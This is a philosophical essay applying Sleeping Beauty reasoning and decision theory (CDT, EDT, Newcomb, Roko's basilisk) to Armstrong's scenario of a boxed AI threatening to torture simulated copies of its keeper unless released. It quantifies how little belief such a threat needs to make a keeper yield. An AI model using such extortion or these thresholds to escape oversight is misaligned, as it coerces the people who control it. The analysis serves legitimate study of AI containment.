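The double halfer also avoids Lewis's two thirds, but only by giving up the usual rule for updating. On Meacham's rule, Beauty first divides her credence among possible worlds, then divides each world's share among her possible locations in it. Learning that it is Monday rules out a location but no world, so her credence in heads doesn't change. Oddly, this rule can give her a credence other than 1/2 that a coin she knows to be fair lands heads. Suppose the researchers toss one coin on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the Tuesday coin doesn't affect when she is woken. When she wakes, her credence that *today's* coin lands heads is 1/2 (the Monday coin lands heads) plus 1/8 (it is Tuesday and the Tuesday coin lands heads), which is 5/8.

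Elga's answer also limits how he can defend claim 3 in his argument about Al. He accepts that Beauty's credence in heads should fall from a half to a third when she wakes, even though she always knew she would wake. So he can't rely on a general rule that credence in a coin toss stays the same until one learns something about the toss. He needs a narrower reason, such as that exactly one man wakes in the coma story however the coin lands.

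### Two answers for Dave

Dave's problem has the same structure. A world without copies corresponds to heads, and a world with copies to tails. Being the original corresponds to Monday, because the original exists either way, and being a copy corresponds to Tuesday.

A halfer leaves the probabilities of the two worlds at $1-q$ and $q$. The world with copies contains $N+1$ people who could be Dave, and each gets an equal share of $q$. Since $N$ of them are copies,

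$$P_{\text{halfer}}(\text{copy})=\frac{qN}{N+1}.$$

A thirder gives each possible position a weight equal to the probability of its world. The original in the world without copies has weight $1-q$. In the other world, each of the $N+1$ people has weight $q$. The weights add up to $(1-q)+q(N+1)$, or $1+qN$, and the copies have $qN$ of this, so

$$P_{\text{thirder}}(\text{copy})=\frac{qN}{1+qN}.$$

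With $q=1/2$ and $N=1$, these formulas give Beauty's credence that it is Tuesday, which is 1/4 for the halfer and 1/3 for the thirder. The gap is much larger when $N$ is large.

| Chance that the copies exist ($q$) | Number of copies ($N$) | Halfer's credence in being a copy | Thirder's credence in being a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Certain | 3 million | 99.99997% | 99.99997% |
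| 1 in 2 | 3 million | 50% | 99.9999% |
| 1 in 10 | 3 million | 10% | 99.9997% |
| 1 in a million | 10 million | 0.0001% | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.00005% | 0.0001% |

The two rules agree when Dave is certain that the copies exist, so the dispute doesn't matter in Armstrong's story as he tells it. It matters a great deal to someone who doubts the AI's word. If that person thinks there is one chance in a million that the AI will make ten million copies, the chance of being a copy is about one in a million on the halfer's rule and 91 per cent on the thirder's.

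The row with one chance in ten also covers the earlier example, in which Dave thinks emulations are 10 per cent likely to be conscious. A halfer would say his credence that he is a copy should be at most 10 per cent, while a thirder would say that being someone in Dave's position at all is strong evidence that emulations are conscious.

The last row applies if the AI runs Dave's five minutes once and branches afterwards, so only one copy exists when he chooses. Under both rules, he should then be nearly certain that he is the original.

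### Which rule is more defensible

The thirder's frequency argument seems even stronger for Dave than for Beauty, but it doesn't refute the halfer. Suppose a million boxed AIs threaten a million keepers, and one AI carries out its plan by making ten million copies of its keeper. Of the eleven million people who hear such a threat, ten million are copies, so a keeper who bets on being a copy wins ten times in eleven. A halfer can accept this because everyone in the story knows that the copies exist, so nobody has to divide credence between a world with copies and one without. The two sides disagree only when $q$ measures doubt about what a single AI will do, and in that case there is only one keeper, so nobody can count frequencies across a million.

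Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, makes a related point in defence of halfing by distinguishing an event's weight from its probability. Zhang also compares Elga's use of indifference to a mistake by the eighteenth-century mathematician d'Alembert. To find the chance of getting heads at least once in two coin tosses, d'Alembert counted three cases (heads on the first toss, tails then heads, and tails twice) and treated them as equally likely. He got two thirds, but the right answer is three quarters.

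Thirders still defend their answer. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) reaches one third by an independent argument and presents the agreement as support for Elga's reasoning. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, imagines that Beauty has a lucid dream on each day, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she can regard the four combinations of day and coin as equally likely. When she wakes, she can rule out Tuesday and heads, which leaves three equally likely combinations. This argument is persuasive for Beauty, who exists on both days even if she sleeps through one of them. It's less persuasive for Dave, because in a world without copies there is no sleeping copy he could have been.

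Elga's argument from Monday carries over to copying. Suppose the AI will toss a fair coin tomorrow to decide whether to make three million copies of Dave as he is today. If a colleague proved to Dave that he was the original, he should surely think the coin equally likely to land either way. The thirder's formula follows if Dave also updates by the usual rule and thinks that, if the copies are made, he is equally likely to be the original or any one of them. On Lewis's version of halfing, learning that he is the original should instead make Dave almost certain, at odds of about three million to one, that tomorrow's coin will land against making the copies. Double halfers avoid this result by changing the rule for updating.

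Thirding therefore has the better argument when a coin or some other known chance decides whether the copies exist. It gives much less guidance when $q$ is a guess. In the 91 per cent example, if Dave's estimate of one in a million should have been one in a hundred million, the answer falls to 9 per cent, and if it should have been one in ten thousand, the answer rises to 99.9 per cent. Nobody can estimate the honesty and abilities of an unfamiliar AI precisely enough to choose between these figures.

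The rule also favours hypotheses that people usually dismiss. Jäger (2021) argues in *Immortal Beauty* that, in a case modelled on Sleeping Beauty, a thirder should be confident of being reincarnated, because being alive is itself evidence for a hypothesis on which one lives many times. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject thirding, while others may accept it as a surprising truth about evidence.

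Even if Dave is undecided between the rules, his credence in being one of the ten million copies should be far higher than the halfer's. If he thinks each rule equally likely to be right and averages their answers, his credence is about 45 per cent. If he gives thirding only a 1 per cent chance, it is still 0.9 per cent, nine thousand times the halfer's figure.

### When the number of copies has no limit

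If $q$ stays fixed while $N$ grows, the halfer's credence never rises above $q$, but the thirder's approaches certainty. An AI could then convince a sceptical thirder that they are probably a copy by threatening to make more copies. The thirder can reply that a threat to make a trillion copies is less believable than a threat to make ten, so $q$ should fall as $N$ rises, but this defence works only if $q$ falls fast enough.

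Let $p_n$ be the probability that the AI makes exactly $n$ copies, and let $E=\sum_n n\,p_n$ be the expected number of copies. The same reasoning as before gives

$$P_{\text{thirder}}(\text{copy})=\frac{E}{1+E},$$

so a thirder's credence depends on the expected number alone. Suppose the chance of two copies is one in two million, the chance of four is one in four million, the chance of eight is one in eight million, and so on without end. The total chance that there are any copies is one in a million. But each case adds one millionth to $E$, and there are infinitely many cases, so $E$ is infinite and the thirder's credence in being the original shrinks to nothing. To avoid this, Dave's credence in a threat must eventually fall faster than the number of copies grows.

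Physical limits on computing keep $E$ finite, but it can still be large enough to make a thirder confident of being a copy. By the estimates used for the computation each run needs, Bostrom's planet-sized computer could replay Dave's five minutes between $3\times10^{22}$ and $3\times10^{25}$ times in one second. A thirder who thought there was one chance in $10^{20}$ that somebody would use such a machine on Dave in this way would be more than 99 per cent confident of being a copy, even on the lower figure.

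Weatherson argues against indifference itself by imagining that Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman named Morgan and writes a serial number on each in invisible ink. If Morgan gives every serial number the same credence, that credence has to be zero, yet she is certain that she has some number. This breaks *countable additivity*, the rule that the probabilities of separate possibilities in an endless list add up to the probability that one of them is true.

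Another of Weatherson's cases causes trouble only because the number of duplicates could be infinite. Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him if it lands on six. Otherwise he will release Odysseus, make two duplicates of him as he was when he entered the room, and tell them the same story. He will then roll again to decide whether to torture both duplicates or make two more of each, and so on until a six comes up. Odysseus seems to have a one in six chance of torture, since that is the chance of a six on the next roll. But if the process stops after one round, the only Odysseus is tortured. If it stops after two, two out of three are, and after three, four out of seven. The share is always more than half, so indifference makes torture more than 50 per cent likely on every possible total. A reasoner who follows indifference therefore has to give up the seemingly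 obvious principle that if something is more than 50 per cent likely on every possible total, it is more than 50 per cent likely. Weatherson would sooner give up indifference. Someone could keep both by limiting the number of duplicates, though Dr. Evil sets no limit in this story.

### Strangers and single-person simulations

Elga's principle doesn't cover invented strangers in Dave's position. It also stops applying if the AI gives each copy a slightly different itch, because the people Dave might be no longer feel exactly alike. Dave then knows which itch he has, but he doesn't know which one the original has.

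For such cases, Bostrom's simulation argument uses the rule that, without special evidence, your credence that you are simulated should equal the fraction of people who live in simulations. He calls this indifference principle "bland" and compares being simulated to carrying a "junk" DNA sequence that has no noticeable effects. If 30 per cent of people carried it, you should think there is a 30 per cent chance that you do, even though the carriers' lives and minds all differ from yours. He also points out that if almost everyone is simulated and everyone bets that they are, almost everyone wins.

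Bostrom's principle is broader than Elga's because it covers strangers, but it applies only once the fraction is known, so it doesn't settle the dispute between halfers and thirders. If Dave gives probability $q$ to a world in which the fraction is $N/(N+1)$ and doesn't change it, the principle yields the halfer's answer. Thirders accept the principle too, but they think Dave should adjust the probability he gives to each fraction to account for his own existence.

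Dave has been told that a high fraction of people in his position are copies. Someone who has received no such message needs another reason to suspect that an AI is simulating them in particular, and such a reason is hard to find. Bostrom estimates that there would have to be about 100 billion "me-simulations", each simulating only one person's life, for every ancestor simulation before most simulated people were in me-simulations. If simulators ran a million me-simulations for each ancestor simulation, only about 0.001 per cent of simulated people would be in one.

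The ratio is less daunting when measured in computation, because 100 billion me-simulations would take about as much brain computation as one ancestor simulation. If simulators divided their computing power equally between the two kinds, roughly half of all simulated people would live in me-simulations, as long as the surroundings and background characters took little computation. Simulators could also run short episodes instead of whole lives. Simulating one fifty-year life takes as much computation as running a five-minute scene five million times. A simulator interested in one decision could therefore ensure that most of the people facing it are simulated, while simulating only a tiny share of human lives overall. But an ordinary person would need evidence that some simulator is interested in a particular decision, and evidence of which decision it is.

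### What could tell a copy from the original

By definition, a copy's experience matches the original's up to the choice, so nothing either of them notices beforehand can show which one he is. Real copies might be imperfect, in which case noticing a flaw in the surroundings would be evidence of being a copy. Noticing no flaw would be weak evidence at best of being the original. Suppose Dave starts with odds of three million to one that he is a copy, and knows that 99 per cent of copies notice a flaw that an original never would. If he notices nothing, the odds fall only to thirty thousand to one. They would fall to even only if all but one of the three million copies noticed a flaw.

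The simulator can also erase the memory of a flaw or rerun the scene. Originals sometimes see odd things too. If copies are twice as likely as originals to see something odd in a given five minutes, seeing it only doubles the odds that you are a copy.

Some philosophers would deny that the two men have the same evidence. Weatherson mentions Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what he or she knows. The original Dave may know that he has hands, while a copy, whose hands are simulated, only seems to know it. On this view the original's evidence rules out his being a copy, and he should give that possibility little credence whatever the indifference principle implies. But a copy who accepted the same theory would reason the same way and be wrong. So even if the theory justifies the original's confidence, it doesn't give a frightened man any way to find out whether he is the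 original.

Dave can still use his memories to estimate $q$. Elga notes that Dr. Evil can trust his memories as accurate records of what happened to Dr. Evil, even while doubting that he is Dr. Evil. Similarly, if Dave remembers that the AI's computer is far too small for millions of runs, or that nobody has ever scanned his brain, those memories are evidence against there being copies. A copy made from an accurate scan would have inherited them from the real Dave, and they would be true of the world outside the simulation. This reasoning works only if Dave can rule out invented memories. Elga assumes that nobody can fabricate memories from scratch, but a simulator that reconstructed Dave from records would invent some, perhaps including a false memory of a small computer.

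Dave will have better evidence of whether he is a copy after he chooses. The AI has threatened to torture every copy that refuses, so if he refuses and nothing happens, either he is the original or the AI has not carried out its threat.

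## What to do if you might be the copy

If Dave accepts that he is probably a copy, he still has to decide what to type. Premise 5 is that he should type what the AI wants. Newcomb's problem is a good test of that premise because the chooser may also be a simulation, but nobody has threatened him.

### Newcomb's problem inside a simulation

William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960 and never published it. According to Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with him, Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box, since he saw no point in fighting "a God-like being".

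CDT's usual advice to take both boxes assumes the chooser knows he is not in a simulation. If the predictor works by simulating him, he may be the simulation, in which case his choice affects what the predictor puts in the opaque box.

| Who the chooser is | Effect of taking one box instead of two |
|---|---|
| The person outside | He gives up the \$1,000 in the transparent box |
| The simulation | The predictor puts \$1,000,000 in the opaque box for the person outside |

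If the chooser thinks the two equally likely, the expected advantage of taking one box, in dollars, is

$$0.5\times1{,}000{,}000-0.5\times1{,}000=499{,}500.$$

CDT therefore recommends taking one box, as it would for anyone whose credence in being the simulation was above 1 in 1,001. *Outside the Box*, a popular account from the physics research foundation FQxI, presents the solution as a rule that you should always assume you are the simulation, which is a much stronger assumption than the argument needs.

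Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, argued for one box on these grounds and used the same idea against a well-known argument for taking both. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who first discussed the problem in print in 1969, imagined a friend who can see into both boxes. Whatever the friend sees, he would want you to take both. Neal replies that if you are in a simulation, the friend may not exist, and that a real friend who understood the situation would advise taking one box. But that advice makes sense only if the friend might be simulated too, because a friend who knew he was outside the simulation would be looking at boxes whose contents could no longer change.

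Aaronson had reached the same solution independently in 2005, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. A reader of the post objected that the solution assumes predicting people requires emulating them completely. The reader was right about moderately accurate predictions, since simple records might be enough for those.

### Whether the copy cares about the money

The simulated chooser will never spend the million dollars. When Aaronson presented the solution again in *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader asked what the simulated chooser would find in the box, and another pointed out that the predictor could end the simulation as soon as it had its answer.

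A chooser who wouldn't care about the original if he learned he was a copy should ignore the possibility that he is one, because nothing he does as a copy affects his own fate. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, as usual. Neal accepts this in his 2026 paper but thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the copy's thoughts are nearly identical to the original's and the copy can never be sure that he isn't the original. Neal also doubts that anyone can coherently care only about "me", because who I am changes from minute to minute, so such a person would have no reason to care about his own future.

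Many people care about their own future without caring about a duplicate, so the argument is safer with a different assumption, which Neal suggests in the 2006 paper. The chooser may have intended all along to give the money to a good cause, in which case it doesn't matter to him who collects it.

EDT also recommends taking one box when the predictor uses a simulation. If the predictor is right with probability $R$, EDT calculates the advantage as \$999,000 times $R$, which is nearly twice CDT's figure when $R$ is close to one. The figures differ because CDT counts only what this chooser's decision causes, while EDT also counts what the decision indicates about the other chooser, who will probably decide the same way.

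### When the predictor uses statistics

If the predictor relies on statistics about similar people, it simulates no one, so anyone facing the boxes can be sure they are not in its simulation. Neal argues in the 2026 paper that they should then take both boxes. He would say the same if the predictor used a simulation that had no experiences. Evidential decision theory still recommends taking only one box in these cases if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, so Neal has to explain why that theory is wrong.

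He starts with a case on which nearly everyone agrees. Susan believes that smoking is harmless in itself, but that a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. She enjoys smoking, and giving it up wouldn't remove the lesion, so she should smoke, even though smoking is a sign that she has it.

Neal then describes an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody. It fills every opaque box if most people would take one box and leaves them all empty if most would take two. Taking one box is evidence that most people do the same, and so that the box is full. But everybody's opaque box has the same contents, so people who take both always leave with \$1,000 more than people who take one. Neal concludes that people should take both boxes here and in the standard problem, where the causes linking choices to predictions are merely harder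 to picture.

A defender of EDT can accept the result for the impersonal version but resist the last step. In the standard problem, the predictor sorts people individually, and those who take one box leave richer on average. Neal answers that the causes of this difference were in place before anyone chose, as they were for Susan.

The philosopher John Pollock supports the same conclusion with a thought experiment about a gene that the predictor uses to make its predictions. If a free test told you which variant you had, you would know what was in the opaque box, and Pollock thinks you should then take both boxes whatever the result. If he is right, you should take both even without the test. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher sympathetic to EDT, replies that the test changes the problem, because once you know the result, your choice is no longer a sign of what is in the box.

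This dispute matters less for Dave than for the chooser in Newcomb's problem. If the AI has only statistics about people like him, he is the original and refusing will not lead to his own torture, so a selfish follower of either theory would refuse.

### Three simulations and a random choice

A predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run several and go by the majority. Neal works out what the chooser should do if the predictor runs three, each with its own random variation. If everyone takes one box with probability $p$, at least two of the three simulated choosers do so with probability

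$$q=3p^2(1-p)+p^3.$$

The person outside then expects $1{,}000{,}000q+1{,}000(1-p)$ dollars. This is highest when $p$ is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. When a simulated chooser occasionally takes both, the others usually outvote that chooser, so the opaque box stays full, while the person outside occasionally collects an extra \$1,000. On average, this strategy earns eight cents more than always taking one box.

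The sum is tiny, but it shows that a chooser and his simulations can do better by sometimes choosing differently from one another. So it is a mistake to treat them as one person making one choice.

Dave can't use the same trick because Armstrong's AI punishes each copy for its own answer, so a majority can't protect a copy that refuses. If Dave let the AI out with probability $x$, his expected loss would be a weighted average of the losses from always releasing it and always refusing, so randomising could never beat the better of those two.

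### How far the simulation argument extends

Cooper and colleagues ask how often doubt about being in a simulation leads a follower of CDT to the policy he would have chosen in advance. They begin with a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. A policy of taking one box is worth \$750,000 on average, compared with \$251,000 for taking both.

This predictor could work by tossing a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random, so it is right half the time. On tails, it simulates the chooser and is always right. The chooser's situation is like Sleeping Beauty's, because there is one chooser on heads and two on tails. A halfer assigns 1/4 credence to being simulated, and a thirder assigns 1/3.

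CDT recommends taking one box under both rules, by \$249,250 for the halfer and about \$332,667 for the thirder. The thirder's figure matches the advance calculation exactly, but the halfer's is too low. There are 1.5 choosers on average, and multiplying the thirder's figure by 1.5 gives \$499,000, the difference between the two policies.

Cooper and colleagues build on a 1997 result by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein to extend this agreement between thirding and advance planning to many other problems. They use a *dependence function* to describe how the behaviour of a predictor, or of anything else that mirrors the chooser, depends on the chooser's probability of taking each action. Simulations can reproduce this function exactly if it is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. Neal's formula for three simulations is such a polynomial, since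 each of its terms is the probability of one combination of simulated choices.

Whenever a problem can be modelled this way, CDT combined with thirding endorses the best advance policy, meaning that a chooser who expects to follow it sees no advantage in departing from it. Cooper and colleagues prove the same for any differentiable function by modelling only how small changes in the chooser's policy affect the rest of the world. For functions that are continuous but not differentiable, they show that increasingly good simulation models lead to the best policy in the limit.

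But CDT may also endorse bad policies. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora are prisoners who each do better by testifying against the other, although both do better if neither testifies than if both do. Theodora takes a drug that makes her forget, decides twice, and helps Dorothea only if she herself chooses silence both times. She behaves as if, for each decision, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and had a five in six chance of doing what the majority did. Dorothea therefore has a credence of 6/7 that she is one of the six simulations.

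Causal decision theory endorses three policies for Dorothea: staying silent 88 per cent of the time, 36 per cent of the time or never. The 88 per cent policy is the best available and the 36 per cent policy is the worst. Always testifying is stable because, if all the other simulations testify, one that stays silent can't change the majority.

The method can fail if the dependence function jumps, as it would for a predictor that filled the box only for people who had no chance of taking both. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a jump, CDT can't endorse the best policy under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. The theory must give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

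The method also assumes that the simulations make their random choices independently, which might not be true of copies of one person. Neal mentions a chooser who "randomises" by checking whether the digits of his phone number add up to an even number. Every accurate copy of him would get the same answer.

A more basic objection is that people can mirror one another without any doubt about who they are. *Can you control the past?* argues that twins whose choices are bound to match show that CDT is wrong, and that uncertainty about who one is can't save it. Cooper and colleagues give the example of twins in differently coloured shoes. Each can see which twin she is, so under CDT she should testify, although both would have been better off committing to silence. Cooper and colleagues' own method avoids this only by letting a chooser give credence to being someone whose experiences plainly differ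 from hers. That may be useful for calculation, but it is hard to see how anyone could sincerely believe it.

The most important restriction for Dave is that the model gives the chooser a single utility function, so the original and the simulations all want the same thing. If Dave is selfish, though, each copy wants to avoid its own torture, while the original wants to survive the AI's release. The theorems then don't guarantee that he will make the choice he would have wanted in advance.

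### When a selfish Dave should give in

Let $p$ be Dave's credence in being a copy, $T$ the harm that a copy suffers by refusing, and $L$ the loss that the original suffers by releasing the AI. If Dave refuses, his expected loss is $pT$. If he releases it, his expected loss is $(1-p)L$. A selfish follower of CDT therefore releases the AI when

$$pT>(1-p)L.$$

Strictly, $T$ is how much worse a copy fares if it refuses than if it agrees. The AI has promised not to torture copies that agree, but it hasn't promised to keep running them. If it would delete them, Dave should subtract from $T$ the value of whatever life they would lose.

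If three million copies certainly exist, the odds that Dave is a copy are three million to one, so he should refuse only if $L$ is at least three million times $T$. If each copy would be tortured for a thousand years, releasing the AI would have to be at least as bad for the original as three billion years of torture for refusal to make sense.

The inequality also gives the shortest period of threatened torture that would make a selfish Dave give in. Suppose the released AI would kill him and he would lose forty good years. Suppose also that a minute of torture is only as bad as losing a minute of good life, which surely understates how bad torture is.

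| What Dave believes | Odds that he is a copy | Torture needed to make him give in |
|---|---|---|
| Three million copies exist | 3 million to 1 | 7 minutes |
| One copy exists | Even | 40 years |
| He is 10 per cent likely to be a copy | 1 to 9 | 360 years |
| He is one in a million likely to be a copy | 1 to 999,999 | 40 million years |

A thousand years is enough in every case but the last, so Dave should give in even if emulations are only 10 per cent likely to be conscious, or if the AI computes the five minutes once and branches afterwards. On these assumptions, he should refuse only if his credence that he is a copy is below about 4 per cent. A halfer who thinks the AI's story very unlikely can have a credence that low, but a thirder may not be able to if the AI threatens to make enough copies.

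A selfish follower of EDT reaches the same inequality. Dave's answer is evidence about what the other Daves will say, but their answers don't affect him. For the same reason, the copies needn't predict the original accurately, because if Dave may be one of the people the AI will punish, he has no selfish reason to care whether the original would make the same choice.

### Why Dr. Evil surrenders

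Under Elga's indifference principle, Dr. Evil should give a credence of one half to being the duplicate. With $p=1/2$, the inequality reduces to $T>L$, so he should surrender if torture would be worse for him than giving up his plan. The principle doesn't determine how bad either outcome would be for him.

Suppose Dr. Evil would accept any amount of pain to see the Earth destroyed. Surrendering would ruin his plan if he is the original on the moon, and wouldn't help it if he is the duplicate, who is in a laboratory and can't destroy anything. He should therefore refuse to surrender, even though he is as unsure who he is as a selfish Dr. Evil would be. Elga's conclusion requires Dr. Evil to be selfish as well as uncertain, and to follow a decision rule, such as CDT, that weighs what his choice would do to him in each position.

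The conclusion doesn't always depend on the exact credence. Weatherson prefers to give Dr. Evil a range of credences that he is the copy. If the range is 0.2 to 0.8 and torture is more than four times as bad as surrender, he should surrender at every credence in the range. If the range is 0 to 1, it includes certainty that he is the original, and at that credence he should refuse, so the inequality no longer settles what he should do.

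### If Dave cares about everyone

Releasing a hostile AI could harm billions of other people. Let $W$ be the total loss to everyone if the original releases it, and let $N$ be the number of copies. If Dave is a copy, giving in spares one copy from torture. If he is the original, giving in costs the world $W$. An impartial follower of CDT who is certain that the copies exist therefore gives in when

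$$\frac{N}{N+1}\,T>\frac{1}{N+1}\,W,\quad\text{or}\quad NT>W.$$

Dave would make the same comparison if he were choosing one rule for all the Daves. If they all refuse, the AI tortures $N$ copies, and if they all agree, it escapes once. CDT now recommends the policy that would be best to choose in advance, because every Dave wants the same thing.

In Armstrong's story, $NT$ is three billion years of torture. If the AI would kill all eight billion people alive, and each would otherwise have had forty good years, $W$ is 320 billion years of life. Dave should then refuse unless a year of torture is more than about a hundred times as bad as losing a good year, which some people would say it is. Counting future generations could make $W$ vastly larger, while any chance that the AI is harmless makes $W$ smaller. The AI can increase $NT$ by making more copies.

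A selfish Dave weighs the same three billion years of torture against forty years of his own life, so the threat is about eight billion times harder for him to resist than for someone who counts everybody.

The reasoning changes if an impartial Dave finds out that he is the original. The AI punishes the copies for their own answers, so his refusal won't cause their torture, and under CDT he should refuse. Under EDT he still compares $NT$ with $W$, because if the copies are accurate, his refusal is strong evidence that they refuse too. How well the AI has copied him does matter for this version of Dave.

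### Torture whatever the copies answer

In another version of the threat, the copies cannot save themselves. The AI says that if the original refuses to release it, it will create several million simulated people, put each through the same conversation, and torture them all whatever they answer. It says it will create none if the original agrees.

CDT gives a selfish Dave no reason to give in. If he is simulated, the AI will torture him anyway. If he is the original, he gains nothing by releasing it and loses $L$. This is true however confident he is that he is simulated.

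EDT gives the opposite advice if the simulated people are exact copies who always choose as the original does. If Dave agrees, the original did too, so the AI made no copies and Dave must be the original. If Dave refuses, the original did too, and Dave is almost certainly one of the millions awaiting torture. Agreeing is therefore much better news, even though it can't rescue anyone already in the simulation. Anyone who thinks Susan should smoke has reason to distrust this argument, because in both cases the chooser gives up something only to avoid bad news.

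The evidence is much weaker if the AI uses invented strangers to avoid having to copy Dave. Suppose that half of all people who hear the threat agree, that each decides independently, and that the AI would create three million strangers. For a halfer, agreeing still lowers the chance of being simulated from almost 100 per cent to about a third.

A thirder has no selfish reason to release the AI, because his answer gives him no evidence about whether he is simulated. Averaged over what the original might do, 750,000 simulated people and half an original agree, and the same numbers refuse. He will therefore be almost certain he is simulated whatever he says.

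If Dave cares about other people, then even under CDT he should weigh $NT$ against $W$, because his refusal would cause the torture of millions if he is the original.

### Choosing a rule before the threat

Some people respond to CDT's trouble with twins by looking for a rule that covers every position they might be in. *Can you control the past?* suggests that attractive versions of EDT need something close to choosing a policy. Dave would then have to choose a rule for himself and all his accurate copies before the AI says anything.

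The right choice for a selfish Dave depends on whether he regards the copies as his own future. On Parfit's view of survival, he has reason to do so, because the copies will continue his memories and character. He would then weigh three billion years of torture against forty years of life, and if the threat were certain to come, he would give in.

Before the threat, a Dave who regards the copies as other people would choose to refuse, because he cares only about the original's loss. But once he has heard the threat and thinks he is probably a copy, he will want to give in. His values haven't changed, but "me" may now refer to a copy. He would therefore have to bind himself to refusing before he hears the threat, even though he will be terrified to refuse afterward.

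The rule may also affect whether the AI makes the threat at all. Let $a$ be the probability that the AI would threaten a keeper who will refuse and then torture the copies, and $b$ the probability that it would threaten one who will give in. For a Dave who counts every copy as himself, refusing is the better rule when

$$a\,NT<b\,L.$$

On the earlier figures, $NT$ is 75 million times $L$. For refusing to be better, the AI would have to be more than 75 million times as likely to threaten a keeper who gives in as to carry out its plan against one who refuses. An impartial Dave replaces $L$ with $W$. If a year of torture is only as bad as losing a good year, refusing is better for him even when $a$ and $b$ are equal.

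The AI could simulate Dave once before threatening him, to find out which rule he follows. The copy in that trial would be much like Newcomb's simulated chooser. He might persuade the AI to leave the original alone by refusing, just as the simulated chooser gets the opaque box filled by taking one box. A copy who cared enough about the original would have a reason to refuse, even under CDT. He would also have to consider whether the AI would still torture him after learning that the threat doesn't work on Dave.

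## Whether the simulator would carry out the punishment or reward

Premise 6 is that the simulator would do what it threatens or promises. If Armstrong's AI would leave the copies alone no matter what they typed, a selfish Dave would have no reason to release it, even if he were sure he was a copy.

### What the runs are for

The AI could simulate Dave to predict his choice, to make its threat believable, or to punish him. To predict his choice, it doesn't need to punish him, because it can stop the simulation as soon as it has an answer.

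Running the simulations does little to make the threat believable, because Dave can't see them. An AI that only claimed to be running copies would sound the same to him. At most, a run could give the AI something to show him, such as a list of the next ten things he will type. That would prove the AI can forecast Dave, but a good behavioural model might also do that without running copies of him.

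Torturing the copies doesn't help the AI escape at any stage. The original Dave can't see the torture before he decides. If he releases the AI, it is already free, and if he refuses and walks out, torturing copies won't bring him back. The copies' answers matter even less, since no copy can open the box. The punishment also takes about 100 million times as much computation as replaying the five minutes. If the AI could run that much computation only after escaping, its threat is only as credible as its chance of getting out without Dave's help.

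### How little belief the threat needs

Dave doesn't have to be sure that the AI means it. Let $s$ be the probability that the AI is sincere, meaning that it makes three million copies and tortures every one that refuses for a thousand years. Suppose that otherwise it makes no copies, and that releasing it again costs the original forty good years. For a selfish halfer, the threshold for giving in is the same 4 per cent or so as before. A selfish thirder gives in when

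$$3\times10^{6}\times1000\,s>40,$$

or when $s$ is above one in 75 million. The halfer's threshold falls to the same figure if the AI certainly makes the copies, perhaps to predict Dave, and only the torture is in doubt.

Even a thirder who is 99.99 per cent sure that the AI is bluffing gives the threat 7,500 times the credence needed to make him yield. To refuse, he must either be much closer to certain that the AI has no motive to punish or have a reason to refuse threats even when they may be sincere.

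### Motives for following through

The AI might have bound itself in advance, for example by rewriting its own program so that it will torture refusers even if it would later prefer not to. This is a *precommitment*, and human emotions can work in a similar way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A proposer who knew that the responder cared only about money would offer a penny, and the responder would accept it. If the proposer knows that the responder has a temper and would reject an insulting offer, he will offer more. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* uses commitment to explain anger, vengefulness and honesty, and argues that such traits can evolve even if the same two people don't meet repeatedly.

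A second possible motive is reputation. On the discussion page for LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk*, a user argued in 2019 that a future AI wouldn't bother to avenge the past unless it was trying to establish credibility. But torturing the copies would build a reputation only if others knew about it, and nobody outside the computer can see the copies suffer. The AI could publish records of the torture, but it could forge them with far less computation. Reputation would be a stronger motive if other AIs could inspect its memory to confirm that the torture happened.

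The AI might also like punishing people, in which case it would need no precommitment. Dave could then believe its threat but not its promise to spare the copies that agreed, and he has a selfish reason to obey only if he believes both. Refusing would be more dangerous if the AI wanted to punish only disobedience.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known argument that a simulator would have a motive to punish appeared in *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*, which a user called Roko posted on LessWrong on 23 July 2010, less than six months after Armstrong's story. The post drew on two ideas from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the forum. One was *coherent extrapolated volition*, his proposal that a good AI should pursue, roughly, what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. The other was *timeless decision theory*, which tells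 an agent to choose as if its choice also determined what every accurate model of it does. Two agents who each know that the other follows the theory can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of choice that Dorothea and her twin face.

The Alignment Forum's page on the basilisk explains how such reasoning could let a later agent threaten an earlier one. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that will exist later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice knows this before he exists because she knows his source code exactly. If she is certain that he will exist, she has a reason to pay. A Bob who followed CDT couldn't threaten her this way. Once he existed, he would see that punishing her couldn't change what she had done, and Alice could tell from his code that he wouldn't punish her. A Bob who followed timeless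 decision theory might reason differently. Alice's picture of him is in effect a copy of his code, so his choice to punish would also determine what she expected of him.

Roko put a benevolent AI in Bob's place. Such an AI would want to exist as soon as possible, because more than 150,000 people die every day without it, some of whom it could have saved. It might therefore have precommitted to punish anyone who knew about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. People who had never thought about the matter would be safe, while those who had thought about this argument would be in the most danger, because they were best placed to model the AI. The argument is called a "basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it is supposedly dangerous.

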